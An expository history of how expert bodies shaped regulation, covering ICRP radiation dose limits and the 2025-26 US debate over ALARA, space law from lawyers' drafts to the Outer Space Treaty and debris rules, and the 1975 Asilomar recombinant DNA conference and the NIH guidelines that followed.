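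Some critics think the straight-line model understates the danger of low doses, and others think it exaggerates the danger, because cells repair damaged DNA and respond differently to small doses. In 2005 the French academies of sciences and of medicine questioned its use at low doses. In 2015 three petitions based on hormesis, the idea that a little radiation is good for people, asked the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to abandon the model, double the worker limit to 100 mSv and raise the public limit to match. The NRC refused in 2021, because it saw no compelling evidence and no authoritative scientific body supported hormesis as a basis for regulation.

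Others think the ICRP understates the risk. It halves the slope of the line at low doses, on the theory that slow exposure does less harm. Researchers who followed nearly 310,000 nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States reported in the *BMJ* in 2023 that deaths from solid cancers rose with dose, including at cumulative doses under 100 mSv, and found little sign of a gentler slope. The study lacked direct data on smoking, which limits the conclusions it supports.

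The linear no-threshold model remains the best working assumption. A 2020 analysis cited by the NRC found that any threshold is unlikely to be higher than 10 mSv, a fifth of the American annual limit for workers. This makes it hard to justify treating every dose under the limit as harmless, although it does not prove that the smallest doses cause cancer.

### Who chooses the experts

The ICRP's Main Commission, which approves its publications, elects its own successors. Radiologists and physicists dominated it for decades, and many members have worked for nuclear agencies or for organisations that use radiation. Karl Morgan, a health physicist and former member, accused it of being too close to the nuclear industry. After the Fukushima accident, a Japanese parliamentary inquiry reported that electricity companies had paid for Japanese members to travel to ICRP meetings.

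The ICRP describes itself as independent. According to NERIS, it has more than 200 members from about 30 countries, all volunteers, and its money comes from organisations with an interest in radiological protection. These could include a regulator, a hospital association or a reactor operator, so whether the ICRP is independent depends on who pays and how much. The ICRP (2026) covers its supporters and finances in its annual report, so outsiders can check. It has also invited open applications for its specialist committees.

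Since the early 2000s the ICRP has consulted the public on its drafts. Roger Clarke, then its chair, had proposed a simpler system in 1999, centred on the dose to the most exposed individual. Radiation protection specialists objected, and the ICRP put full drafts online for comment in 2004 and 2006. The recommendations it published in 2007 kept much more of the 1990 system than Clarke's proposal had. Consultation changed the text, though most people who comment on such drafts already work in the field.

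The ICRP cut the dose limit for workers in 1990 and for the eye in 2011. Both changes made work more expensive for hospitals and reactor operators, which does not fit the charge of capture by industry very well. The complaint about self-selection is harder to answer. Specialists are well placed to estimate how many workers will die at a given dose, but have no special authority to decide how many deaths are acceptable. Governments formally make that choice when they write the limit into law, but in practice most have adopted the experts' figure.

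The ICRP also overlaps considerably with government. Of the seven people on the group that now plans its next recommendations, the ICRP lists one as working for the French nuclear safety authority and another, ICRP chair Werner Rühm, as working for Germany's radiation protection office. Such members can take a recommendation to the officials who will have to apply it, which helps explain why ICRP recommendations become national rules.

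### The American order of 2025 and what followed

On 23 May 2025 President Donald Trump signed *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order meant to speed up the building of reactors. The order claims that models with no safe threshold "lack sound scientific basis". Trump told the NRC to reconsider both the linear model and ALARA, and to consider "determinate radiation limits", meaning fixed limits below which no further precautions would be necessary. The NRC had nine months to propose new rules and 18 months to finish them.

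The Department of Energy, which has its own rules for its reactors and contractors, moved first. In January 2026, Camacho reported that an internal memo had ended the department's use of ALARA (*DOE eliminates Eisenhower-era radiation standard to boost nuclear projects*, 2026). A spokesperson denied it the next day, telling ExchangeMonitor that the standards had not changed "as of now" (*DOE denies ditching ALARA*, 2026). By July, the Associated Press was reporting that the department had stopped using the principle.

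The NRC published its proposal that month. It kept the linear model because it found no "consensus-supported, regulation-ready alternative". It also rejected fixed limits for cancer risk because scientists do not agree on a threshold. The proposal keeps the worker limit at 50 mSv a year but would let workers exceed some annual limits if their doses over several years stayed within a ceiling. On the science, the NRC agreed with the ICRP and disagreed with the president who had ordered the review.

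The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed to remove ALARA ("as low as reasonably achievable") from its regulations. It argued that "reasonably" had lost its meaning in practice, and that inspectors and licensees had come to expect any available reduction in dose, whatever the cost. In place of ALARA it proposed a "graded approach", with stricter precautions as doses approach the limit. Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, told reporters that the agency was "just removing the ambiguity" (McDermott (2026), *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*).

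The NRC wants the graded measures to stop doses from going over the limit, whereas ALARA also required employers to reduce doses that were already under it. Under the linear model, which the NRC still accepts, those lower doses carry some risk. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, makes this objection in *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* (2026) and accuses the NRC of giving in to political pressure. The America First Policy Institute's *Comments Supporting Replacement of ALARA and Further Review of Radiation Dose Limits* (2026) welcomes the end of ALARA and asks the NRC to reconsider the limits and the linear model too.

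The NRC's case against ALARA is weaker than its case for keeping the model. In 2021 it told the petitioners that ALARA requires only reasonable measures, and it still considers that correct. Its main new evidence is that licensees vary widely in what they spend to avoid a given dose, and usually spend more than its own benchmark. It expects to save the whole industry only about $9.5 million a year, although this leaves out benefits it could not quantify. Existing safety programmes would still comply, so many plants may change nothing.

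The NRC also argues that the change would be compatible with the Convention on Nuclear Safety, because a licensee who follows the graded approach has, by definition, kept doses as low as reasonably achievable. Other countries may find that hard to accept, since the convention lists compliance with dose limits as a separate duty.

The new rule is late. In March 2026 NRC officials said they were on target to finish by the 23 November deadline, according to Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026). The public comment period on the radiation proposal closed on 31 August, and the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), a group that promotes advanced reactors, lists 17 February 2027 for the final rule in its timeline.

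### The next recommendations

In 2021 the ICRP committed itself to reviewing its 2007 recommendations, and it expects to publish new ones around 2030. Task groups are working on the science, ethics and practice. A planning group under Simon Bouffler of Imperial College London is to settle the structure of the new recommendations, assign writers to each part and consult international organisations about the likely effects.

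The ICRP is also reviewing the meaning of "reasonable". *Revisiting Tolerability and Reasonableness in the System of Radiological Protection* (Schneider, Martinez and colleagues, 2026), which Rühm co-wrote, treats the search for reasonableness as central to applying the ICRP's system. In July 2026 Rühm also addressed American radiation protection specialists at a session on reconciling US policy with global standards (ICRP, 2026). If both timetables hold, American regulators will drop ALARA about three years before the ICRP publishes its next account of it.

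## Outer space: the lawyers' drafts and the UN treaty

Lawyers returned to the idea of free skies after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. States had chosen sovereignty over their airspace in 1919, but no treaty set its upper limit, and Sputnik crossed dozens of countries without anyone asking their permission.

Governments largely settled the question of satellite overflight by not objecting to it. Jasentaliyana (1965) notes in *Role of International Organizations in the Development of a Legal Order* that no state had publicly protested when satellites passed overhead. A US deputy secretary had even said his country would have no basis for objecting to a Soviet reconnaissance satellite. Germany and Britain had wanted opposite things in 1910, but the two countries that could launch satellites in the late 1950s both benefited from being free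 to fly them.

The UN also moved quickly. In November 1957, less than six weeks after Sputnik, the General Assembly said that space should be for peaceful purposes only (Masson-Zwaan, 2023, *Widening the horizons of outer space law*). A year later it set up a temporary Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, which it made permanent in December 1959. The space lawyers were therefore never the only ones working on rules for their field, unlike the radiologists in 1928.

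### The private drafts

Many of the ideas were older than Sputnik. *Concepts of Space Law Before Sputnik* (Doyle, 1997) finds them scattered through decades of legal writing in several languages. Vladimir Mandl, a Czech lawyer, argued in 1932 that anyone who launched a spacecraft should pay for damage to third parties even without proof of fault, because the public and the courts would know little about the technology. He also thought that national sovereignty extended only as far as the atmosphere. In 1956 C. Wilfred Jenks, a British lawyer at the International Labour Organization, suggested that the UN General Assembly could gradually make the rules for space.

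After Sputnik, professional bodies turned such ideas into resolutions and codes:

- The American Bar Association resolved in 1959 that celestial bodies (the Moon, planets and so on) should not be open to "exclusive appropriation".
- M. S. Smirnoff, a Yugoslav lawyer, gave the International Astronautical Federation a draft convention the same year. It reserved space for peaceful use and proposed a new UN agency, which launching states would have to tell about every flight in advance.
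- The International Law Association resolved at Hamburg in 1960 that no state should have sovereignty or other exclusive rights in outer space.
- The Inter-American Bar Association approved a "Magna Carta of Space" at Bogotá in February 1961. Its author was William Hyman, a New York lawyer. Like most of the other texts, it treated space as peaceful, open to everyone and closed to national claims.
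- The David Davies Memorial Institute, a research body in London, published a draft code in 1962. It put the top of airspace at 80 kilometres, a boundary on which states have still not agreed.

The Institut de Droit International came last and could consult the others' work. Its space commission, with Jenks as rapporteur, was already active during the 1961 session in Salzburg (Institut de Droit International, 2017). Jenks finished a preliminary report in August 1962. According to the contents list of the Institut's yearbook, he surveyed proposals from ten organisations, including two Soviet ones, and then set out what they had in common (Institut de Droit International, 1963).

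Jenks found no ideological split between Soviet and Western writers on the fundamentals, although they differed over timing and detail. Some of the sharpest disagreements were among Western lawyers. Myres McDougal, an American professor, thought a general code of space law was neither likely nor desirable yet, and preferred separate agreements on narrow subjects such as radio frequencies. Rolando Quadri, an Italian member of Jenks's commission, held that military activity in space was lawful, that states could one day acquire sovereignty over parts of a celestial body by actually governing them, and that liability without fault went too far.

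The Institut sided against Quadri on all three points. On 11 September 1963, in Brussels, it adopted 15 principles. The English version, *The Legal Regime of Outer Space* (Institute of International Law, 1963), opens by saying that the Institut would welcome the inclusion of these principles in a treaty or declaration. Three months later, the General Assembly adopted its own Declaration of Legal Principles, resolution 1962 (XVIII).

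### Clause by clause

The table compares the Institut's principles with the declaration, as printed in the *Juridical Yearbook* (United Nations, 1963), and with the Outer Space Treaty, signed in January 1967.

| Subject | Institut, September 1963 | UN declaration, December 1963 | Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriation | No appropriation of any kind | No "national appropriation" | As in the declaration | Kept, in narrower words |
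| Peaceful purposes | Exclusively peaceful use of space and celestial bodies | A common interest in peaceful use, in the preamble only | Exclusively peaceful use of celestial bodies; no weapons of mass destruction in orbit | Weakened |
| State authorisation | Launches only under a state's authority | States must authorise and supervise private activities | As in the declaration | Kept |
| Registration | Prompt registration of every launch with the UN or a new body | A reference to national registries, but no duty to register | As in the declaration | Left to the Registration Convention of 1975 |
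| Rescue | Help for astronauts from states and from other astronauts; prompt return home | Help from states; prompt return | Help from states and from other astronauts; prompt return | Kept, with details in the Rescue Agreement of 1968 |
| Liability | For any damage, irrespective of fault | For damage, with no mention of fault | As in the declaration | Weakened, then partly restored in 1972 |
| Harmful experiments | Further international arrangements to prevent the risk | Consultation before any experiment that might interfere with other states | As in the declaration | Replaced by a duty to consult |
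| Contamination | Precautions for Earth, space and celestial bodies | No rule | Duty to avoid harmful contamination | Dropped, then restored |
| Dead satellites | Recover them or, at a minimum, silence their radios and remove other effects, where practicable | No rule | No rule | Dropped |

The Institut's principle would have applied to companies as well as governments that claimed part of the Moon. The UN text is narrower and bars "national appropriation". The difference looked unimportant in 1963, but lawyers have argued ever since about how much the UN wording covers.

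The Institut asked for a stronger commitment to peaceful use than the superpowers would accept. Both wanted to keep their military satellites, and the words "exclusively peaceful" might have given other states a reason to object to them. At a UN debate on 5 December 1963, Argentina's delegate regretted that the declaration did not explicitly limit space to peaceful purposes (United Nations, *International co-operation in the peaceful uses of outer space*, 1963). The treaty goes further than the declaration, but the phrase "exclusively for peaceful purposes" still applies only to the Moon and other celestial bodies. In orbit, the treaty prohibits only nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction.

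States returned to liability and registration in later treaties. Under the Liability Convention of 1972, a launching state must pay for damage on the ground or to aircraft in flight whether or not it was at fault, but for damage in space the victim has to prove fault. The Registration Convention requires states to send the UN details of the objects they launch. It does not require them to mark those objects, although the Institut had wanted this.

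### Where the UN's wording came from

On subject matter, the Institut's text and the UN's overlap heavily, and the Institut published first. The dates still leave little room for influence on the declaration:

1. In September 1960 President Eisenhower proposed to the General Assembly an agreement that celestial bodies were "not subject to national appropriation by any claims of sovereignty".
2. In December 1961 the Assembly unanimously commended to states the principle that space and celestial bodies are free for all to explore and not open to national appropriation. The United States had proposed the text.
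3. In the first half of 1962 the Soviet Union gave the UN committee's Legal Subcommittee a draft declaration of basic principles. Both superpowers also submitted proposals on rescuing astronauts, and the Americans submitted one on liability.
4. In August 1962 Jenks finished his first report for the Institut.
5. During 1963 American and Soviet diplomats spent about six months negotiating a joint declaration in private.
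6. In September 1963, while those talks were under way, the Institut adopted its principles.

The Institut's preamble cites the Assembly's resolutions of 1961 and 1962, so the lawyers were restating what governments had already agreed about appropriation.

The unusual phrases in the declaration also come from governments. Its preamble opens with "inspired by the great prospects opening up before mankind", the same words that open the Soviet draft of 1962, which the United Nations reproduced in the Legal Subcommittee's report. The ban on appropriation "by claim of sovereignty" is close to Eisenhower's sentence of 1960. None of the Institut's distinctive rules, such as liability irrespective of fault or the duty to silence dead satellites, appears in the declaration. If the diplomats had been working from the Institut's text, at least one of these rules would probably have influenced the wording.

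The American Bar Association, a private body, may have had some influence earlier. It used the word "appropriation" in 1959, a year before Eisenhower did. In *The Evolution of the Outer Space Treaty*, the NASA lawyers Dembling and Arons (1967) mention the association's resolution and then describe "a similar concern" among officials, but they do not claim that one led to the other. The UN committee also gave its own warning in 1959 that claims to exclusive rights over celestial bodies could cause serious problems. The Antarctic Treaty of the same year gave diplomats an official model, and Dembling and Arons think the American and Soviet drafts of 1966 plainly borrowed from it.

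Doyle argues that readers can trace the link between the early writers and the UN's work by checking how much of the UN texts had already appeared in print. Such overlap shows that the ideas were available, but not that delegates took them from those writers. For example, Mandl's 1932 book included liability without fault, but by the time states wrote it into the 1972 convention, they had already used similar rules for nuclear accidents and for damage that foreign aircraft cause on the ground, so they did not need his book.

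### The "Magna Carta" claim

Hyman's charter, which sometimes gets credit for shaping the UN's principles, was early enough to have done so. The Inter-American Bar Association approved it ten months before the Assembly's resolution of December 1961. But the principles it shares with the declaration were already familiar when the association approved it. Eisenhower had made his proposal, and the UN committee's 1959 report had suggested that space might be free for everyone to explore and use.

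No official acknowledgement supports the claim either. In the debate of 5 December 1963, delegates explained why agreement had become possible, citing the August 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in space, the October resolution against putting weapons of mass destruction in orbit, and the work of the Legal Subcommittee. No speaker that morning mentioned Hyman, the Institut or any other lawyers' association. On the present evidence, the charter resembles the declaration but did not influence it, though a letter or a negotiator's memo could still show otherwise.

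Scientists have a better claim to have shaped the declaration. The first speaker that morning represented COSPAR, the Committee on Space Research, which an international union of scientific bodies had set up. In 1958 a predecessor of COSPAR's advisory group had warned that a careless experiment, such as a nuclear explosion on the Moon, could ruin later research, and had called for a code of conduct. In May 1963 the UN's Scientific and Technical Subcommittee made a recommendation on harmful experiments, and Czechoslovakia's delegate officially stated at the December meeting that one of the declaration's principles reflected it. The subcommittee consisted of government delegates, however, and COSPAR's influence on its recommendation is harder to measure.

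Australia wanted to link the duty to consult explicitly to COSPAR's advisory group. Governments left the group out and kept the decision to consult for themselves. COSPAR later wrote spacecraft sterilisation standards that space agencies still use.

### People in both rooms

Manfred Lachs, the Polish jurist who chaired the Legal Subcommittee and later became a judge at the International Court of Justice, is the obvious candidate for a go-between, and Ukraine's delegate praised his efforts in the December debate. But he was not among the twelve lawyers who sent comments on Jenks's report, and his committee's two leading members were writing the treaty text elsewhere. Jenks knew the private drafts better than anyone, but he worked for an international organisation and represented no government in the talks.

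Grigory Tunkin, head of the Soviet foreign ministry's legal department, took part in both the UN and Institut discussions. He addressed the Legal Subcommittee on 28 May 1962 and commented on Jenks's report as a member of the Institut's commission. His government already had its own draft, so he was better placed to bring Soviet views to the Institut than to bring the Institut's views to Moscow.

Oscar Schachter, an American lawyer at the UN, argued in the 1950s that space should be free to use like the high seas. In 1959 he wrote the only surviving record of a small working group that prepared the UN committee's legal conclusions, including the idea of free access. His case comes closest to an expert bringing his own idea into an official text, but the United States had arrived with a draft of those conclusions.

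### Who had no say

van Eijk (2025), in *The exclusive making of space law*, used records from 18 archives to reconstruct how the declaration and the treaty came about. Space lawyers often describe the process as unusually inclusive, because the committee worked by consensus and the Assembly adopted the results unanimously. In van Eijk's account, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a text in secret, showed it to their allies, and then presented it to everyone else as the committee's work. In November 1963 their negotiators agreed to oppose any amendments. The American ambassador, Adlai Stevenson, told the Assembly a month later that the declaration was the result of public debate.

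The two powers also controlled who joined the committee. It had 18 members in 1958 and 28 by the end of 1961, and it did not grow again until the 1970s. When African membership came up in 1961, a British official instructed his delegates to "get rid of the 'African addition' point at once". Chad, Morocco and Sierra Leone did join that December, after Moscow apparently blocked Nigeria at the last minute.

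Some members of the UN committee found it hard to take part in its work. Chad's ambassador to Washington also covered the committee and both its subcommittees, and in June 1962 he was his country's only representative at a technical meeting in Geneva. Chad spoke twice in the first ten years. Meetings moved between New York and Geneva at short notice, and delegates who worked in French or Spanish sometimes received key documents weeks after the committee had approved them. African diplomats in the United States also faced racial segregation. A roadside diner in Maryland refused to serve Chad's ambassador while he was on his way to present his credentials at the White House.

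India had expert lawyers and a seat in the negotiations but little influence on the text. Its delegate, Krishna Rao, wanted a complete ban on military uses and binding rules against contamination. The United States and the Soviet Union confined peaceful use to the declaration's preamble and cut the environmental wording. In 1966 Rao brought a full draft treaty to the committee. Lebanon's delegate persuaded him not to submit it because it might upset the superpowers' cooperation, and no copy has been found. Liberia's president proposed a moratorium of perhaps five years on space experiments that states had not approved in advance, but the treaty was already finished. The *New York Times* printed it four days before the UN Secretariat received a copy.

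India's pressure did have one visible effect. In 1966, American officials accepted a Soviet sentence on harmful contamination, partly because they expected it to reassure non-aligned countries. The contamination rule in the 1967 treaty therefore owes more to India's complaints than to the Institut's eleventh principle, although both asked for much the same thing.

The archives show clearly who wrote the text, but not that a more open process would have produced a better treaty, since the two states that could launch spacecraft might have refused to sign such a treaty. Van Eijk acknowledges that the committee completed many more binding treaties before it expanded than afterwards.

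The private bodies were hardly more open. Of the twelve lawyers who commented on Jenks's report, one came from Latin America and none from Africa or Asia. In 1962 Henri Rolin, the Institut's president, complained that new states' representatives were "often without any legal knowledge at all", though he promised to reserve some non-voting seats for their jurists. If Ghana or Indonesia had wanted a different law of space, its government would have found little help in the lawyers' drafts.

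### Whether states kept the rules

The French delegate warned in 1963 that the declaration was only a statement of intention and that legal duties would have to come from treaties. The treaty followed within four years, and more than 110 states have joined it, including every major space power.

States have largely respected the rule against appropriation. None has claimed any part of the Moon, although both superpowers left flags there. The main challenge concerned geostationary orbit, where a satellite stays over the same point on the ground. In 1976 a group of equatorial countries claimed the parts of this orbit above their territory, but other states rejected the claim.

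Canada invoked the liability rule after a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor broke up over its northern territories in January 1978 and scattered radioactive fragments. It claimed about C$6 million, and the Soviet Union paid C$3 million in 1981. No state is known to have put a nuclear weapon in orbit, but in 2024 the United States accused Russia of developing a nuclear device to destroy satellites. Russia denied this and vetoed a Security Council resolution that restated the treaty's ban on nuclear weapons in orbit.

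### Space debris: the lawyers and the engineers

The Institut's tenth principle, on dead satellites, was an early attempt to deal with space debris. States ignored it in 1963, when there were few satellites. By the 1990s thousands of dead satellites, rocket stages and fragments were circling the Earth, and at orbital speed even a small fragment can destroy a working satellite.

The International Law Association adopted a treaty-style instrument on damage from space debris at Buenos Aires in August 1994. States would have to prevent debris, share information about it, consult each other and negotiate in good faith, and a launching state would be liable for the damage its debris caused. The instrument also covers dispute settlement. It addresses a gap in the 1972 convention, under which the owner of a satellite hit in orbit must find out whose debris it was and then prove fault.

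The UN committee never opened treaty talks on it, probably because by 1994 governments were well aware of the military and economic interests at stake in space. Van Eijk records that Karl-Heinz Böckstiegel, the German lawyer who chaired the Association's space law committee, suggested in 1987 that the Outer Space Treaty might not have succeeded so widely if governments had been more aware of those interests. A state with hundreds of old objects in orbit also had good reason to avoid new liability.

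The space agencies took a different route. NASA and its European, Japanese and Russian counterparts formed the Inter-Agency Space Debris Coordination Committee in 1993. Its members represent their agencies, so it is not a professional body in the sense used here. In 2002 it issued guidelines that engineers could build into a mission:

- Satellites and rockets should release as little debris as possible in normal operation.
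- Operators should empty leftover fuel and discharge batteries at the end of a mission, so that old hardware does not explode.
- Nobody should deliberately destroy an object in orbit if that would create long-lived debris.
- An object in low orbit, below 2,000 kilometres, should come down within 25 years of the end of its mission.

The UN committee based its seven guidelines on this work, and the General Assembly endorsed them in December 2007. The UN version is voluntary and omits the 25-year figure. As with radiation limits, the numbers became binding through national rules. Several countries require a debris plan before they license a satellite, and in 2022 the US communications regulator cut the period for low orbits to five years.

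The agencies' text succeeded because the people who wrote it also ran the missions, and most of them were already making the design changes it recommended. It did not call for any government to pay for past debris. Compliance is uneven, and the guidelines do not stop a state from testing a weapon. Russia blew up one of its own satellites in November 2021, creating more than 1,500 trackable fragments.

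### Space resources: the Hague building blocks

Space mining has made the words "national appropriation" important again. In 2015 the United States passed a law that lets its citizens own the minerals and water they extract from asteroids or the Moon. Luxembourg followed in 2017. Both governments argue that a company can own what it digs up even though no state claims the ground, much as fishermen own their catch but not the sea. Critics reply that the treaty bars appropriation "by means of use", and that granting mining rights amounts to appropriation. If states had adopted the Institut's 1963 wording, which excluded appropriation of any kind, the American and Luxembourg position would be much harder to defend.

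The Moon Agreement of 1979 was meant to lead to an international regime for space resources, but fewer than 20 states joined it and none of the main space powers did. Lawyers, companies, universities, space agencies and governments later formed the Hague International Space Resources Governance Working Group. It began work in 2016, with Leiden University as its main host. Some participants came from ministries, so the group was only partly a professional body.

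In November 2019 the group published "building blocks" for an international framework. They would let operators acquire rights in extracted material under national law or international agreements, and would have other states recognise those rights. They provide for safety zones around mining sites, and for states to avoid harmful contamination and share the benefits of mining, but they exclude compulsory payments to other countries. This is close to what Luxembourg and the United States already wanted, but many developing countries want much more.

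A similar idea soon appeared in the Artemis Accords, a non-binding set of principles that the United States and seven partners signed in October 2020. The Accords also accept resource extraction and provide for safety zones, and more than 50 states have now signed them. The resemblance is weak evidence of influence, because American law already allowed extraction and the law of the sea has provided for safety zones around offshore installations since 1958.

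Luxembourg and the Netherlands submitted the building blocks to the UN committee's Legal Subcommittee as a working paper in 2020. In 2021 the subcommittee created a working group on space resources, whose members are governments, and gave it a five-year plan that runs to 2027. The group's main task is to draft recommended principles, which the General Assembly might then adopt in a resolution.

As of 2026, the building blocks remain a working paper before the UN committee, and neither the committee nor the General Assembly has endorsed them. Delegations can borrow from them but are negotiating their own text, which would only be a recommendation.

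## Recombinant DNA: the 1975 Asilomar conference and the rules that followed

Researchers make recombinant DNA by cutting a piece of DNA from one organism and joining it to DNA from another. They usually attach the piece to a vector, such as a virus or a plasmid (a small ring of bacterial DNA), which carries it into a host bacterium. The bacterium then copies the piece every time it divides.

Unlike the space lawyers, who had proposed rules for governments' rockets, the biologists who first asked for limits on recombinant DNA would have to follow them in the laboratories they ran. No state regulated the work in 1973.

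### The warning and the halt

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into the bacterium *E. coli*. The *Asilomar Case Summary* explains that geneticists liked *E. coli* because it was easy to grow and reproduced quickly. But it also lives in the human gut. Colleagues warned Berg that escaped bacteria might spread a cancer virus, and he postponed the experiment. Many people entering the field were biochemists with less experience of biological hazards than microbiologists, according to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*, a regulatory overview.

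At the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids in New Hampshire in June 1973, Herbert Boyer of the University of California described a simple way to move genes into *E. coli* that he had developed with Stanley Cohen of Stanford. The participants voted to alert the US National Academy of Sciences and, by a narrower margin, to make the warning public. Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, who chaired the meeting, wrote the warning as a letter, which *Science* printed that September.

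The Academy asked Berg to lead a committee, whose eleven members included Boyer and Cohen. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues' *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, published in July 1974, asked scientists everywhere to join the committee in deferring two types of experiment until the hazards had been evaluated. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to DNA that can copy itself in a new host. The paper also asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American biomedical research, to set up an advisory committee, and proposed an international meeting.

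Governments responded quickly. The NIH created its committee in October 1974. Britain's Medical Research Council told its laboratories to observe the halt, and a British working party under Lord Ashby recommended in January 1975 that the research continue with precautions.

### Matching containment to risk

The international meeting took place from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. According to Berg, Baltimore and colleagues' *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA*, 83 of the 155 participants came from American institutions, 51 from institutions abroad and 21 from the press. The organisers invited people who were doing or planning the research and experts on its hazards, but did not ask governments to send representatives. The NIH's National Cancer Institute and the US National Science Foundation funded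 the meeting.

The participants disagreed about the risks. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, now wanted to end the halt without detailed rules. Lawyers told the scientists that their universities could be liable if somebody fell ill. The organisers drafted a statement at the end of the third day, and the participants debated and amended it section by section, voting by show of hands. When the organisers redrafted it afterwards, they dropped a section on checking compliance, which the meeting had not discussed and which mainly suited American institutions. The Academy approved the statement in May.

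The final text, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues' *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), rests on two principles. Researchers should make containment an essential part of designing an experiment, and its effectiveness should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. Physical containment keeps organisms inside the laboratory. Biological containment means using hosts and vectors that can hardly survive or spread outside it. The statement has four levels:

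| Risk | When it applies | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Researchers can assess the hazard accurately and expect very little | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | The organism is new but unlikely to cause more disease, resist treatment or behave differently in nature | Restricted access, no pipetting by mouth, safety cabinets for work that creates aerosols |
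| Moderate | The organism could well cause disease or ecological disruption | Gloves, air pressure below that outside, filtered vacuum lines, weakened hosts and vectors |
| High | The harm could be severe | Air locks, showers, treated air and waste, rigorously tested hosts and vectors |

Suppose a laboratory in 1975 wanted to copy random fragments of monkey DNA in *E. coli*. It would have worked through the scheme like this:

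1. It would start from the statement's view that DNA from warm-blooded animals, and especially primates, is more likely than other animal DNA to contain hidden viruses that can infect people. Nobody would know in advance which fragments carried one.
2. It would therefore need a moderate-risk laboratory.
3. It would also need a host and vector with a proven inability to grow well outside the laboratory.
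4. Once it had fully characterised a fragment and found nothing dangerous, it could switch to an ordinary host and vector. It could move down to a low-risk laboratory when safer hosts and vectors became available.

The same laboratory could have started work on frog DNA at the low-risk containment level, using the safest host available, unless that species of frog made a toxin or carried a dangerous virus.

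Step 3 required bacteria that did not exist yet. Berg and colleagues expected them soon, but Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, took more than a year to produce a strain that the NIH would approve. The strain needed a nutrient that the human gut does not supply, and bile killed it.

Some experiments were to be postponed entirely, including copying DNA from highly dangerous microbes, copying toxin genes, and growing more than 10 litres of bacteria that could make harmful products.

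The scientists could not measure the danger without doing experiments, and doing experiments meant taking some risk. Philippe Kourilsky, a French participant, later described this difficulty, writing that benefits and hazards were "locked up in concentric circles of ignorance" (quoted in *Trust in Science*). The Asilomar scheme got round it through containment, which let researchers begin with strict precautions and relax them as they learned more.

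### How grant conditions gave the text force

The NIH's advisory committee met the day after Asilomar ended and recommended the conference's text as interim rules for scientists with NIH grants. It then spent most of 1975 on a fuller version. Donald Fredrickson, the NIH's director, held a public hearing in February 1976 and issued the guidelines on 23 June.

The NIH guidelines kept both Asilomar principles. The four levels of physical containment became P1 to P4, and *E. coli* hosts fell into three classes, EK1 to EK3, according to how well researchers had disabled them. In an EK2 system, no more than one cell in 100 million could perpetuate the foreign DNA outside special laboratory conditions. The NIH prohibited most of the experiments that the conference had deferred and added a ban on deliberately releasing recombinant organisms into the environment. It also set stricter rules than Asilomar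 for random primate DNA, which now required a P3 laboratory with an EK3 host or a P4 laboratory with an EK2 host.

The 10-litre limit is the strongest evidence that the NIH worked from the Asilomar text, because 10 litres is not a natural boundary in biology. The NIH still uses the figure to define large-scale work. Asilomar was also linked to the NIH through Curtiss, who attended the conference and sat on the NIH committee, and Singer, one of the five organisers, who worked at the NIH. The NIH would probably have issued some rules without Asilomar, since it had its own committee and a British report already existed, but the conference gave it a graded scheme that most leading researchers had already accepted.

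The NIH guidelines were not law, but a university that ignored them could lose its grants. Scientists had to describe their experiments before starting, and each university needed a committee to review them. Later versions required a university that took NIH money for recombinant DNA research to follow the guidelines in all such research, whoever funded it. This worked well for universities, which depended heavily on federal money, but companies that took none could choose whether to follow them.

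Asilomar's influence extended beyond recombinant DNA. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* (2025) credits the Asilomar statement with influencing the four biosafety levels that laboratories around the world now use. That is plausible, but American health officials were already sorting microbes into numbered risk classes before 1975, and Berg and colleagues used those classes.

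### Britain and the rest of Europe

In Britain, a second working party, under Sir Robert Williams, proposed a code of practice in 1976, and the government set up the Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group to review experiments. Trade unionists and representatives of the public sat on it beside scientists. From 1978 British regulations required anyone planning such work, including companies, to notify the authorities, an obligation American law never imposed. Sydney Brenner, a British organiser of Asilomar, later devised the group's new method of estimating risk.

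Other European countries mostly adapted the British or American rules. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) describes the European Molecular Biology Organization, a scientists' association, as a key actor in issuing guidelines on both sides of the ocean. In 1990 the European Community made notification and containment compulsory in its member states. No worldwide treaty for laboratories followed. The Cartagena Protocol of 2000 deals mainly with moving modified organisms between countries and leaves laboratory containment largely to national standards.

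### The bills that failed and the rules that loosened

In 1977 members of the US Congress introduced more than a dozen bills to extend the NIH rules to companies. Senator Edward Kennedy wanted a national commission to regulate the research. Representative Paul Rogers wanted the health department to do it, and wanted to give towns less freedom to set stricter rules. When a House subcommittee opened hearings, it called Singer as the first witness and quoted the warning from the 1973 Gordon Conference.

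By then many scientists thought a law would be worse than the risk. More than a hundred participants in the 1977 Gordon Conference signed a letter against the bills. Specialists who met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, that June agreed that inserting foreign DNA could not turn the laboratory strain of *E. coli* into an epidemic germ. Kennedy withdrew support for his own bill in September, and Congress passed none of the bills.

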